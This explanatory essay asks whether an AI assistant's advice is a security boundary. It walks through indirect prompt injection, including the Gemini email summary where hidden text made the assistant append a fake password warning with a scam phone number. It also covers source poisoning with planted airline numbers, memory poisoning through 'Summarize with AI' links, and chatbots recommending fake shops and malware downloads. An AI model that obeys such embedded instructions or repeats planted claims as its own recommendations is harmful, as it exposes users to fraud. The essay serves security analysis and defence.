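# Is an AI assistant's advice a security boundary when an attacker controls it?

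## How an assistant's answer can carry an attack

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer a user's questions. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, the AI summaries at the top of search results, and the button in an email program that summarizes a long message. Much of what goes into these answers comes from people whom neither the user nor the company behind the assistant has vetted, such as people who write web pages or send emails. Some of them are fraudsters, who may be able to influence an assistant's recommendations by placing text where the assistant will read it.

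Attacker-controlled advice is a recommendation in an assistant's answer whose decisive content, such as a phone number, comes from someone trying to harm the user. The harm happens when the user calls the number, buys from a recommended shop, or pastes a suggested command into a computer. The attacker doesn't have to break into the company's servers or guess the user's password.

A security boundary separates parties with different levels of trust, and the vendor promises to defend it and to repair it when it fails. The separation between one customer's mailbox and another's is an example. If such a boundary protects the assistant's advice, a fraudster's number in an answer is a security breach. If not, the case looks more like social engineering, which means deceiving a person into doing something harmful instead of breaking a technical control. The two are unusually hard to tell apart here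 because of how language models take in text.

### One stream of text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. That text has to include any information specific to the case that the model needs to consider. When a user presses a button to summarise an email, software joins the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into a single sequence and passes it to the model. When a user asks a question about the world, the software first runs a search and adds passages from the pages it finds, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model generates its answer from the whole sequence, including any sentences a fraudster wrote in the email or web pages.

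Developers label the text a model reads by its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which tags mark each stretch of text as coming from the system (the company's instructions), the user, the model itself or a tool. Outside material, such as a web page, gets the tool tag. The roles are ranked. The model may use tool text to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in it. However, the tags are themselves text in the same stream, and the scheme works only as far as the model has learned to follow them.

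Ye and colleagues built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role tags, so that only the tags differed. Then they wrapped an entire conversation about gardening in user tags and looked at the parts written in the style of the model's own private reasoning. The probes rated those parts 85% likely to be the model's reasoning and 2% likely to be the user's words. Style outweighed the tags, which weakens them as a defense because anyone can imitate a style, even when a company controls the tags.

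The gardening conversation is a case study on one open model, though the researchers saw the same pattern in the other models they tried. Their measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an assistant that can take actions, such as sending files) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Still, crude attacks have become much less effective. When the researchers hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, it worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Text that imitated a more trusted role worked in more than half of the attempts.

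Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field of a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, so the database never interprets data as a command. In December 2025 David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for data and instructions. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark outside material more clearly. Both help, but neither builds the missing distinction into the model. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely, and suggests treating a language model as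 an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that has some power and that an outsider can persuade to use it. An email summariser has very little power of the ordinary kind, but it can put words in front of the user.

A further difficulty would remain even with better-engineered tags. Suppose a document contains a request to send the finished report to a certain address. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that if the user has asked for a summary, the request is part of the content to summarise, but if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. A filter that looked only at the document would lack the information to distinguish the two cases.

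### Orders to the model and false facts

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In the early cases, the user was the attacker, typing something into a chatbot to make it abandon its instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a reversal in which the user becomes the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. The National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains invisible text telling the recruiter's software to approve the application. One poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

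Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on products available at the time. They found that when Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in the user's browser, it would act on text the user could not see. Much of their paper deals with stolen data and hijacked tools, but they also foresaw that an attacker could get the assistant to recommend a scam website as trustworthy. Users who had learned to be wary of phishing emails might still believe a search engine's answer.

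Vendors now describe the technique in similar terms. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a third party misleading the model through malicious instructions in the conversation, and calls it "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". This definition is slightly awkward here because it covers only the deception of the model. In the cases that matter for this question, the model's answer then deceives the user as well.

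An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it instructions, by planting false facts where it will find and repeat them. This is called source poisoning. BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes a harmless demonstration in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, placing himself first and citing an invented contest in South Dakota. The article contained no hidden text or message to a machine, yet within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to anyone who asked. The technique does not always work. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article to claim the title, the assistant she tested kept naming Germain. He attributes this mainly to the other pages that had mentioned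 his claim by then, including his own BBC story debunking it.

The two techniques differ in how easily they can be filtered. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested both against a system that screens each item before an assistant stores it in long-term memory. The system caught about 83% of indirect prompt injections but let through all 360 plain false statements, which were typically claims such as that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the user had 20. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut the assistant's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi's company builds the system, so he had no reason to make it look bad. He argues convincingly that an injection is recognisable as an order addressed to the model, while a false statement has the same form as a true one, so a filter would already need the correct answer to reject it.

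Research on web-style retrieval is consistent with this. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) presents a detector trained to spot instruction-like text that conflicts with the user's request. The detector caught only 0.7% of passages that merely stated false facts, such as the wrong number of episodes in a television season, whereas the same model had caught 14.3% before this training. Training it to recognise instructions had apparently made it worse at detecting false facts. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of how to corrupt an assistant's answers with a single planted document, also treats declarative misinformation as related to prompt injection but distinct from it.

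The distinction may make no difference to the user. Chang and colleagues give the example of a $500 invoice containing an instruction to report the total as $50. If the sender had typed $50 as the total instead, the summary would have contained the same figure and misinformed the user equally. The first case is recognisable as a malfunction because the assistant departs from the user's request on a stranger's instruction, whereas in the second it does what the user asked, but with false information. A vendor that readily accepts the first as a security bug may well decline the second.

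### The Gemini email summary

The clearest published example of attacker-controlled advice concerns Gemini in Google Workspace, Google's suite of email and office programs. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described it on 10 July 2025 on the site of 0DIN, a bug bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024 to pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws in AI models. Some news reports credited Marco Figueroa with the discovery, but according to 0DIN's *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), a researcher using the name "blurrylogic" found it, and the disclosure dated from 4 February 2025.

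The attacker sends an email whose visible text can be anything unremarkable. Below that text, the attacker hides an instruction to Gemini, for example in white letters on a white background, to end its summary with a particular warning. The attacker words the instruction as an order from someone with authority over Gemini. The email needs no link or attachment, which are what most often give a phishing message away.

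The recipient then asks Gemini for a summary. Gemini processes the message's underlying code, where white text is as readable as black, so the hidden passage becomes part of its input. In the demonstration, Gemini ended its summary with the warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and that the user should call a phone number and quote a reference code. In a real attack, a fraudster would answer the call and ask for the password or something more valuable.

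The attacker could see the whole message, but the spam filter, according to Figueroa, detected only harmless prose. The recipient saw an ordinary email with some blank space, and then a security warning in the panel where Gemini's answers appear. In a variant described in 0DIN's record, the user asks for a summary of all unread mail and need not look at the attacker's email at all. Google's name was on the panel, but Google had no part in writing the warning. Figueroa thought the warning would look like an alert from Google itself, while 0DIN's record describes it as appearing to come from Gemini.

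In Chang and colleagues' classification, this attack is hidden, changes only the content of the answer, and leaves the user's task intact, since the recipient still gets a summary. They note that the last two properties together make an attack hard to catch. Checking the assistant's actions or whether it completed the task would not reveal the attack, because the assistant was supposed to write a summary and did.

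The demonstration showed that an outsider could put his own warning into Gemini's answer, but it did not test whether people would ring the number. Google said at the time that it had no evidence of such attacks in the wild, according to Tom's Guide. Johnivan (2025), in *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*, added that neither the person who found the flaw nor 0DIN knew of a verified case. Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Google told one outlet that some of its defences were still to come. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), the company said it had updated its models to recognise instructions of this kind and to block phishing links. Blocking links would not have stopped the demonstrated attack, which used a phone number.

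0DIN's record has a field for the security boundary involved in each case. The entry here is "Prompt Injection", which is a technique, so it doesn't identify the boundary or who had promised to defend it.

### A text message that costs money

If the victim calls a phone number, the outcome depends on the conversation. The victim may grow suspicious, or the person on the other end may talk them into something unrelated to the original warning. A simpler example makes it easier to see who did what.

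A shortcode is a short phone number for text messages, five or six digits long in Britain. People use shortcodes to vote in television contests or give to charity, and texting some of them adds a charge to the sender's phone bill. *Quick guide to premium rate services (PRS)* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that providers of these services must make the cost clear. Suppose a user receives a message that seems to be from a parcel company and asks an assistant to summarise it. The assistant replies that a delivery is waiting and that the user should text a certain word to a shortcode to release it, but does not mention a price. The user sends the text and is charged, but there is no parcel.

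This example is hypothetical, and there appears to be no recorded case of an assistant advising its user to send a paid text. The closest case is a flaw in Gemini on Android phones, which has since been fixed. Jungco's (2026) *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that crafted notifications, including text messages, could alter what Gemini said aloud, though the researchers found no use of the flaw in real attacks. Fraud through paid texts does happen without an assistant. Malwarebytes' *Fake CAPTCHA scam turns a quick click into a costly phone bill* describes web pages that pose as a test for robots and run up international message charges on the visitor's phone.

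The possible loss is modest and varies by country. One British network caps the charge at £40 for each shortcode text and £240 a month, according to Virgin Media's *Managing my shortcode texts*. The trick would be harder to profit from in the United States, where three large carriers agreed in 2013 to stop billing for commercial premium texts after years of complaints about unauthorised charges, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced. Verizon said it would do the same. Paid texts for charitable and political donations continued. The small sums are part of what makes the example useful, because no stolen password or emptied account distracts from the fact that the loss comes entirely from one piece of advice and one act.

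The attacker could produce this answer in either of the ways described above. The message might contain a hidden order telling the assistant to add the advice about the shortcode, as in the Gemini demonstration. Or it might openly state that the recipient must text the word to release the parcel. The instruction in the second version is addressed to the customer, and the assistant only passes it on. This version counts as source poisoning because it plants a false belief about a parcel. A genuine charity appeal could also tell readers to text a word to a shortcode.

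How the assistant words a fraudulent request also matters. "The sender asks you to text this word to this number" is an accurate summary, and the user still knows who is asking. "Text this word to this number to release your parcel" presents the sender's claim as the assistant's own recommendation. The two sentences differ by a few words, and an assistant that isn't under attack might produce either.

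Almost nothing in this story was a technical fault. The phone sent the text its owner told it to send, and the network charged the set rate. The assistant had no ability to send texts. The only possible fault is that the model followed a hidden instruction it should have ignored, if the attacker's message contained one. The attacker wrote the advice, the assistant delivered it, and the user acted on it. The question is whether any of these steps crossed a boundary that the assistant's maker was obliged to defend.

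## Recorded cases, by how much of the answer the attacker controlled

The steps in the shortcode example are easy to tell apart because the example is invented. In real cases, a user who gets a false phone number from an assistant usually can't tell how it got there. The assistant may have made a mistake, a fraudster may have planted the number on a web page, or someone may have secretly given the assistant an instruction. An outsider's control over the answer can range from none to the exact wording, and only some of these cases count as attacker-controlled advice.

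The published figures cover bad answers, targeted brands, planted pages and attempts at manipulation, but not how many people acted on an answer or how much money they lost. The only evidence of those losses comes from the stories of a few individual victims.

### Wrong numbers without an attacker

For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI search products: ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, Gemini, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews places a written summary above Google's search results, and AI Mode turns the search into a conversation. The products supplied a phone number 91% of the time. Seer then looked for each number on the company's customer service pages and found it there in 64% of cases. It counted the remaining 36%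 as incorrect.

Large companies have many phone numbers, and one missing from the customer service page may still reach the right company, so "incorrect" is too strong a word for these numbers. Seer gives the hotel group IHG as an example. Google's AI Overview gave one number, another AI model gave a different one from a complaints website, and IHG's own site listed several by country. Seer concedes that all of them may lead to IHG. The agency also compared the numbers with the companies' official Google business profiles. Only 27% matched, but it does not treat the other 73% as errors.

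Seer ranks Gemini best, at 89% accuracy, and ChatGPT worst, at 68%. Seven scores of 68% or more cannot average 64%, so the ranking must use a different measure from the headline figure.

A smaller test in the same article is easier to interpret because the tester presumably knew the right answer. Seer's founder, Wil Reynolds, asked six AI models for his agency's phone number. Four gave a number, and one of those four was right.

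In Seer's test, when an answer cited a web page, the phone number appeared on that page 93% of the time, so the models were mostly copying numbers and seldom inventing them. Third parties ran 59% of the cited sources, including GetHuman, a directory of customer service numbers, and consumer complaint boards where members of the public can post. A number copied from such a page might be out of date, belong to another department, or come from a fraudster, and Seer's method cannot distinguish these cases. The agency began its test after a Reddit user posted a ChatGPT answer with a scam number for Chase, but it never says how many of the numbers it collected were scams.

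Seer sells companies help with how they appear in AI answers, so an alarming error rate is good for its business. Its counts may well be sound, but they don't measure attacks, so the 36% is not a rate of attacker-controlled advice.

Assistants can also give costly advice when no fraudster is involved. The British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, on subjects such as personal finance, legal queries, health and travel, and found inaccurate and unclear answers that could prove expensive to anyone who followed them. The cause matters for classification, though it may hardly matter to the person who loses money. A vendor can treat honest mistakes as a quality problem and improve average accuracy, but an adversary looks for the failures that the average hides.

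*Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, published by the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ, describes a case between error and attack. A scammer emailed the writer's partner, and Google's AI Overview wrongly described the email as genuine. Consumer NZ suggested to Google that such an answer could make people more vulnerable to scams, and Google replied that the vast majority of its AI Overviews are helpful and factual. The scammer wrote the email but, as far as anyone has shown, had no hand in the answer about it. The answer helped the scammer, but "attacker-controlled" is the wrong description because the assistant supplied the verdict that the email was genuine.

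### Planted phone numbers

Luck plays a smaller part when the fraudster writes the pages that the assistant reads. In *Engine Fault* (October 2025), Alice Woodard, an analyst at Cyjax, a company that tracks online threats, described 154 web addresses posing as support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. All the pages carried the same phone number, and one repeated it nine times. The pages had no formatting, which made them unattractive to human visitors but easy for a search engine's software to read. Their owner had not set up the addresses to receive email. Woodard infers that the owner only wanted to get the number into search results and have people ring it.

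This is a plain example of source poisoning. Woodard describes a false fact repeated often and mentions no hidden instructions to a language model. Much of the technique is older than AI search. She also found an earlier campaign against customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which relied on the standard markup that websites use to tell Google they answer a particular question. The same page can therefore put the fraudster's number in both ordinary search results and an assistant's answers.

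Two months later the security company Aurascape reported how assistants used such material. When its researchers asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them the number of a fraudulent call centre and labelled it the official line. When they asked how to book a British Airways flight, they got the same number, described as a "commonly used" reservations line. Google's AI Overviews showed several more false Emirates numbers, with step-by-step booking instructions.

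The assistant gave the same number for two rival airlines, which suggests that these were not isolated errors, and Aurascape traced the material to its sources. Someone had uploaded documents to hacked government and university websites, and had filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and the fraudulent numbers. Much of the text consisted of short questions and answers, which a language model can quote with little change. The assistant worked as its designers intended, but it used bad material. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead researcher, stressed that this was neither a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its rules) nor a case of the model making up a number.

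Aurascape believes it found the first real campaign of this kind, which is doubtful given Woodard's report and the complaints about Google that had appeared by August 2025. Aurascape also sells AI security products. Its specific examples establish that assistants gave out planted numbers, but it doesn't report how often they did so.

In several tests, the assistant gave the airline's correct number but had drawn on pages that also contained scam numbers. Deng takes this as a warning that the assistant's sources are already contaminated and that more false numbers will reach its answers in time. It could equally mean that the assistant had processed the false numbers and still selected the correct one. Deciding between these readings would require repeated tests over several months.

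Automated campaigns against a far wider range of companies came to light in September 2026. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz built a system to detect such attacks and found 374 well-known brands among the targets. These included airlines such as Lufthansa and United, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government and university websites and on social networks. The fraudsters mixed emojis and unusual characters into their phone numbers so that filters would miss them but language models could still read them.

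Search engines have long treated university sites as more trustworthy than unknown ones, so a fraudster who can post on a university site gains some of that trust. Pages planted there are also hard to remove. A university can delete a post it discovers, but copies survive in web archives such as archive.org, and assistants continue to draw on them. The researchers concluded that taking down individual pages was futile.

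The 374 brands are those that fraudsters had targeted. Assistants had given a false number for fewer brands, but it is unknown how many. The researchers reported documented cases to Google and OpenAI, and neither company accepted them as security flaws.

Globes also reports that a professional-sounding agent answers the calls, offers to help with the cancellation or booking, and charges far more than the official rate. Some callers may get roughly what they wanted and never learn that the agent was an impostor, which would make the victims hard to count.

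In all these cases the attacker controlled the phone number, which is what does the harm, but had less control over the rest of the answer. The fraudster can't choose who asks, make the assistant use his page over the airline's, or decide how confidently it presents the number. He plants the same claim in many places and waits. He may still influence the wording more than it seems. The web addresses in Woodard's collection began with "official", so an assistant that calls such a number official may be repeating the fraudster's own description.

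### People who rang

Jacobs's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* recounts the clearest case of a loss. Alex Rivlin, an estate agent in Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle for a European cruise and rang a false number that Google's AI Overviews had shown him. The transaction seemed routine, but within 24 hours fraudulent charges appeared on his credit card.

The case of Marcia Hannon is better documented, except on the point that matters most here. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that Hannon was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their seventies and eighties, and that Swiss International Air Lines had changed one of their flights. The phone number on the tickets no longer worked, and after more than an hour in the airline's online chat queue she still had 47 people ahead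 of her. So she searched Google and rang the number it displayed.

A man answered immediately. He promised new tickets and a refund for the old ones, and sent her a form with the Swiss logo to authorise the payment. Moments after she signed it, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from Whop, an online marketplace with no connection to the airline. She reported the fraud and learned that American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped it.

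Couch-Friedman's article is about false numbers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but she reports only that Google displayed Hannon's number. It could have come from an ordinary search result, as such numbers did for years before AI summaries existed. Hannon's case is therefore weak evidence about assistants, though it is good evidence of how the fraud works on the telephone.

Woodard also cites a Reddit user who had asked how to contact United Airlines and said that Google's AI returned the number from Woodard's collection of fake pages. The user called it but became suspicious and hung up when a person answered immediately, without a menu or queue. The same quick answer must have been a relief to Hannon. Whether a false number leads to a loss depends partly on how the caller's day has gone, which no test of an assistant's answers can measure.

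There is little evidence beyond these individual cases. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that AI Overviews repeatedly displayed fraudulent support numbers and that victims reported losses. However, an AI system wrote the summary from news coverage, so it may rest on the same few stories, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as the organisation's official view. Couch-Friedman, who takes up travellers' complaints for a living, says she regularly deals with people who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended. She can judge how common such losses are among the people who write to her, but not among everyone who searches.

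### Fake shops

In a large test of shopping advice in September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. The brands ranged from large ones such as Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller ones. Podqi asked the same prepared questions about each brand, covering online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

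Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Podqi's count includes answers that warned the shopper away from the site. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it, as Landymore (2026) also reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. The other 34% mentioned it without comment. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site.

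If 9% of answers contained a risky site and 57% of those recommended it, then about 5% of all answers advised the shopper to buy from a risky site.

Even that is not the rate an ordinary shopper would meet, because the share of risky answers depended heavily on the question. It rose to 16% when Podqi asked about international delivery or local versions of a brand's website. Risky links were also about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. The overall share fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a few weeks in September. The assistants may have improved, or the figure may be unstable, so the result may not hold for other periods.

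Podqi sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and it also decided which sites were risky. It counted shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains (web addresses their owners had given up). These categories differ in how much of the answer an attacker controlled, but neither Antipov nor Landymore says how the 9% divides among them.

A shop that impersonates a brand fits the definition of attacker-controlled advice, because a fraudster chose the address and built the site to take visitors' money. A seller of counterfeits fits less well, because the customer does receive a bag, though not the one pictured. An abandoned domain may have no attacker yet, but Antipov points out that a fraudster could later acquire it and open a fake shop there, so that an assistant's old answer would send people to that shop. The fraudster would have gained control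 of the advice after the assistant gave it, without planting anything for the assistant to read.

Some of the answers were plain errors. The assistants occasionally invented regional shops for brands that had none. In one case Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic. The published accounts don't show whether the site's owner made that claim first or Perplexity added it, so it's unclear how much of the answer an outsider wrote.

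Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its good results in independent tests but admitted that no system is perfectly accurate.

Earlier in the year, a British scam-checking service called Ask Silver had found a less ambiguous case. TechSpot's *PSA* reported in June 2026 that fake shopping sites were appearing in ChatGPT's answers. According to Landymore, these were clones of well-known brands' defunct websites, built to steal the bank details of anyone who tried to buy. Ask Silver also has a service to promote, but a cloned shop that collects card numbers is the work of a criminal by any definition.

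### Recommendations planted in memory

In every case described so far, the outsider stated something false and the assistant treated it as true. There is less evidence outside the laboratory of attempts to give assistants instructions. The Gemini email summary, in which the attacker dictated an entire security warning, gave an outsider more control over the answer than any other case described here, but it was a demonstration with no verified victims. The best collection of real attempts comes from Microsoft, whose researchers found that marketers were responsible.

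Most major assistants accept web links that open them with a request already typed in. A website can put such a link behind a button marked "Summarize with AI", so that clicking it opens an assistant with a request to summarise the page. In the cases Microsoft collected, the link also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Many assistants now have a memory that carries facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the instruction there, it may favour that company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks about something else.

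Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants that passed through email over 60 days. They found about 50 different self-promoting prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Some prompts were written only to make the assistant treat the company as a good source, while the most aggressive inserted paragraphs of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Free tools that generate the links explain much of the spread, since a website owner only has to install a plugin. The tools' makers openly advertise them as a way to get cited more often.

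These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that their effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and that several tricks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Its most alarming story, about a finance director who commits millions to a supplier because of a memory planted in an assistant, is hypothetical. The counts probably understate the number of attempts, because the researchers looked only at links in email traffic and would have missed most buttons that visitors found while browsing the web.

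Here the stranger's words arrive in the user's own message, because the user's click put them there. In the injections in the previous section, the words arrived as part of a document, and a model that followed its role tags perfectly would have distrusted them. In this case, following the tags perfectly would, if anything, make matters worse, because the model would correctly conclude that the request came from the user. A careful user could read the full text in the link's address before clicking, but a button offering a summary gives little reason to look.

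Microsoft's description leaves it unclear whether a marketer counts as an attacker. Microsoft calls the practice poisoning and compares it to adware, software that installs itself unasked and displays advertisements, but it also states that every case involved "real companies, not hackers or scammers". A company that wants more customers does not normally want to harm them, and its product may be good. Businesses have tried to influence search rankings for as long as search engines have existed, and few people would describe a hotel that pays for better placement as attacking its guests.

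Unlike ordinary marketing, the planted memory is hidden from the user. An advertisement is recognisable as one, and even a page written to rank well in a search engine competes with other pages. The planted instruction changes how the user's own assistant weighs the competition. When the subject is a medical treatment or an investment, that can do real damage, whatever the company intended. But attacker-controlled advice, as defined here, requires someone who is trying to harm the user, and most of these companies probably were not, so "manipulated" describes their recommendations better.

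The marketers' case nonetheless looks more like a technical fault than the airline scams do. The marketers are mostly legitimate businesses, but they got their own standing instructions into a place that is supposed to hold the user's wishes. The airline fraudsters are plainly criminals, but the assistant that repeated their numbers was working as designed. A vendor that ranked reports by the outsider's motive would put the airline scams first, even though the marketers' button seems to be the more serious software failure.

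A fraudster could use the same button. Microsoft also warns that many of the sites that asked for trust have comment sections and forums, and that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may extend that trust to strangers' posts there. A marketer could then help a criminal without either knowing about the other.

### Links to malware

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign in which the bad advice was a download link. Its Defender Experts team, which investigates attacks on customers, had found websites imitating those of popular free hardware-monitoring utilities, such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor. People reached the sites through AI chatbots and manipulated search results. The attackers wanted to use other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, which is known as cryptojacking. They imitated these utilities because the people who download them tend to own the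 powerful graphics cards that make cryptojacking profitable.

Help Net Security's *AI chatbot recommendations lure users to cryptojacking malware sites* reports that in April 2026, users who asked chatbots where to download the software received links to sites that the attackers controlled. The download contained the genuine program alongside a malicious file, so users had no immediate reason to worry. The malicious file installed a remote-control tool, which the attackers used to deliver the mining software. The mining stopped if the owner opened Windows Task Manager to see what was slowing the machine down. Microsoft linked more than 150 web addresses to the operation from March onwards, and warned that the attackers could later use their access to steal data or hold the machine to ransom.

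The attackers controlled only one link in the answer, as with a fake shop. They gained far more from the user's next step, because someone who installs a fake utility gives them control of the computer, while a shopper who trusts a fake shop loses a payment. The case also complicates the idea that attacker-controlled advice involves no break-in. Nobody broke into the chatbot, but the attackers deceived the user into installing ordinary malware, which any security team would record as a compromise of the user's machine.

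The evidence that chatbots played a part is weaker than the evidence for the malware. Microsoft drew on records from VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses for malicious content. Some of the traffic data attached to the fraudulent addresses suggested that visits may have come from chatbot conversations. Microsoft said its account was "based on observed patterns and correlated data sources". The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than Aurascape's direct observation of a false number in an answer. Microsoft did not say what share of the victims came from chatbots and what share from ordinary search, where the same sites also appeared.

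A second trap appeared about 45 minutes after the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its V4 model, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Reveals How Attackers Use ChatGPT, Claude, and DeepSeek Branding*. Someone put up a fake page for the model on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page had the company's real logo and genuine test results, and its creator had tuned it to rank well in searches for the download and to appear in AI-assisted search results.

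The timing helps explain a pattern in the other cases. On launch day there are few genuine pages about where to get the product, so a false one has little competition. Small brands, and brands' regional shops that few people have written about, are in a similar position all year, which may be why Podqi found more risky links for small brands. Thomas Germain's hot dog title was easy to plant because hardly anyone else had ranked journalists by that skill. Large airlines such as Emirates fit the pattern less well because plenty has been written about them. In that case, the fraudsters had to produce pages in bulk and hack into respectable websites to compete with the genuine pages.

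The companies that run the assistants are best placed to find out how often people act on such answers. Once investigators have identified a fraudulent shop or download site, a company could search its records for answers that contained the address and often see whether the user clicked on it. Calls are harder to track, because the user can dial the number on another device. For the airline scams, which account for most of the known victims, the company would see only that the assistant had answered and the user had left.

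## What makes something a security boundary

The travellers who rang false airline numbers were defrauded, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant's maker had a security failure. Microsoft has published the most detailed account by a large vendor of what it counts as a security failure, and it covers Windows.

### Three kinds of protection in Windows

Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, first published in 2018 and revised in October 2024, defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. A domain is a part of the system with its own permissions. The kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory and hardware, is one domain, and the programs a person runs are in another. The kernel boundary is meant to stop a program without administrator rights from reading or changing the kernel's code and data.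 If such a program can do either, Windows has a flaw, whatever the program's author intended.

A web browser's security boundary is closer to the case of an assistant. It includes the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's data, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the bank balance in the next. It also keeps websites away from the browser's own code. The boundary doesn't cover whether a website's content is true, so a browser that displays a fraudster's false phone number for Lufthansa exactly as he wrote it is working correctly.

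When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify a fix. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, it normally considers the flaw only for a later version, though it may make exceptions. By default, a component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. Under a rule like that, a new kind of product has no security boundaries until its maker names them.

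Microsoft lists ten security boundaries and promises to repair flaws in them. It makes the same promise for a list of security features, each with a stated goal. BitLocker, for example, encrypts a disk so that nobody can get at the data while the device is turned off. Microsoft also lists defence-in-depth features, which lower the risk of an attack but may have limits built into their design. It does not promise to repair these when someone finds a way round them. One of them shuffles the positions of programs in memory to make it harder for an attacker to predict where to aim, but the attacker may still guess correctly or discover the layout by other means.

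Microsoft withholds the promise because bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself. The attacker must also exploit a flaw in a real boundary or start with another technique "such as social engineering". This reasoning makes sense for shuffled memory but applies poorly to an assistant's advice, where deceiving the user is the whole attack and the attacker has no further boundary to cross.

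### A prompt that asks for consent

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, looks like the closest thing in Windows to an assistant's advice, because the outcome seems to depend on a person's decision. When a program tries to make a system-wide change, Windows asks the person at the keyboard to approve it. An ordinary user has to enter an administrator's password, while an administrator only has to click. Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature and offers no bounty for flaws in it. An older Microsoft page, *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, states that a way to bypass the administrator's consent prompt is not a vulnerability.

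Microsoft's documented reasons for withholding the promise concern the design of Windows rather than people clicking "yes" without thinking. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert at the company, set them out in *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* in February 2007, a few weeks after Vista went on general sale. When an administrator approves a program, it runs in the same account and on the same desktop as programs nobody has approved. Malware that never asked for approval can therefore alter a file or setting that the approved program will later rely on, and so gain that program's powers. Microsoft deliberately left some of these routes of attack open so that older software would keep working and the system would be easier to use.

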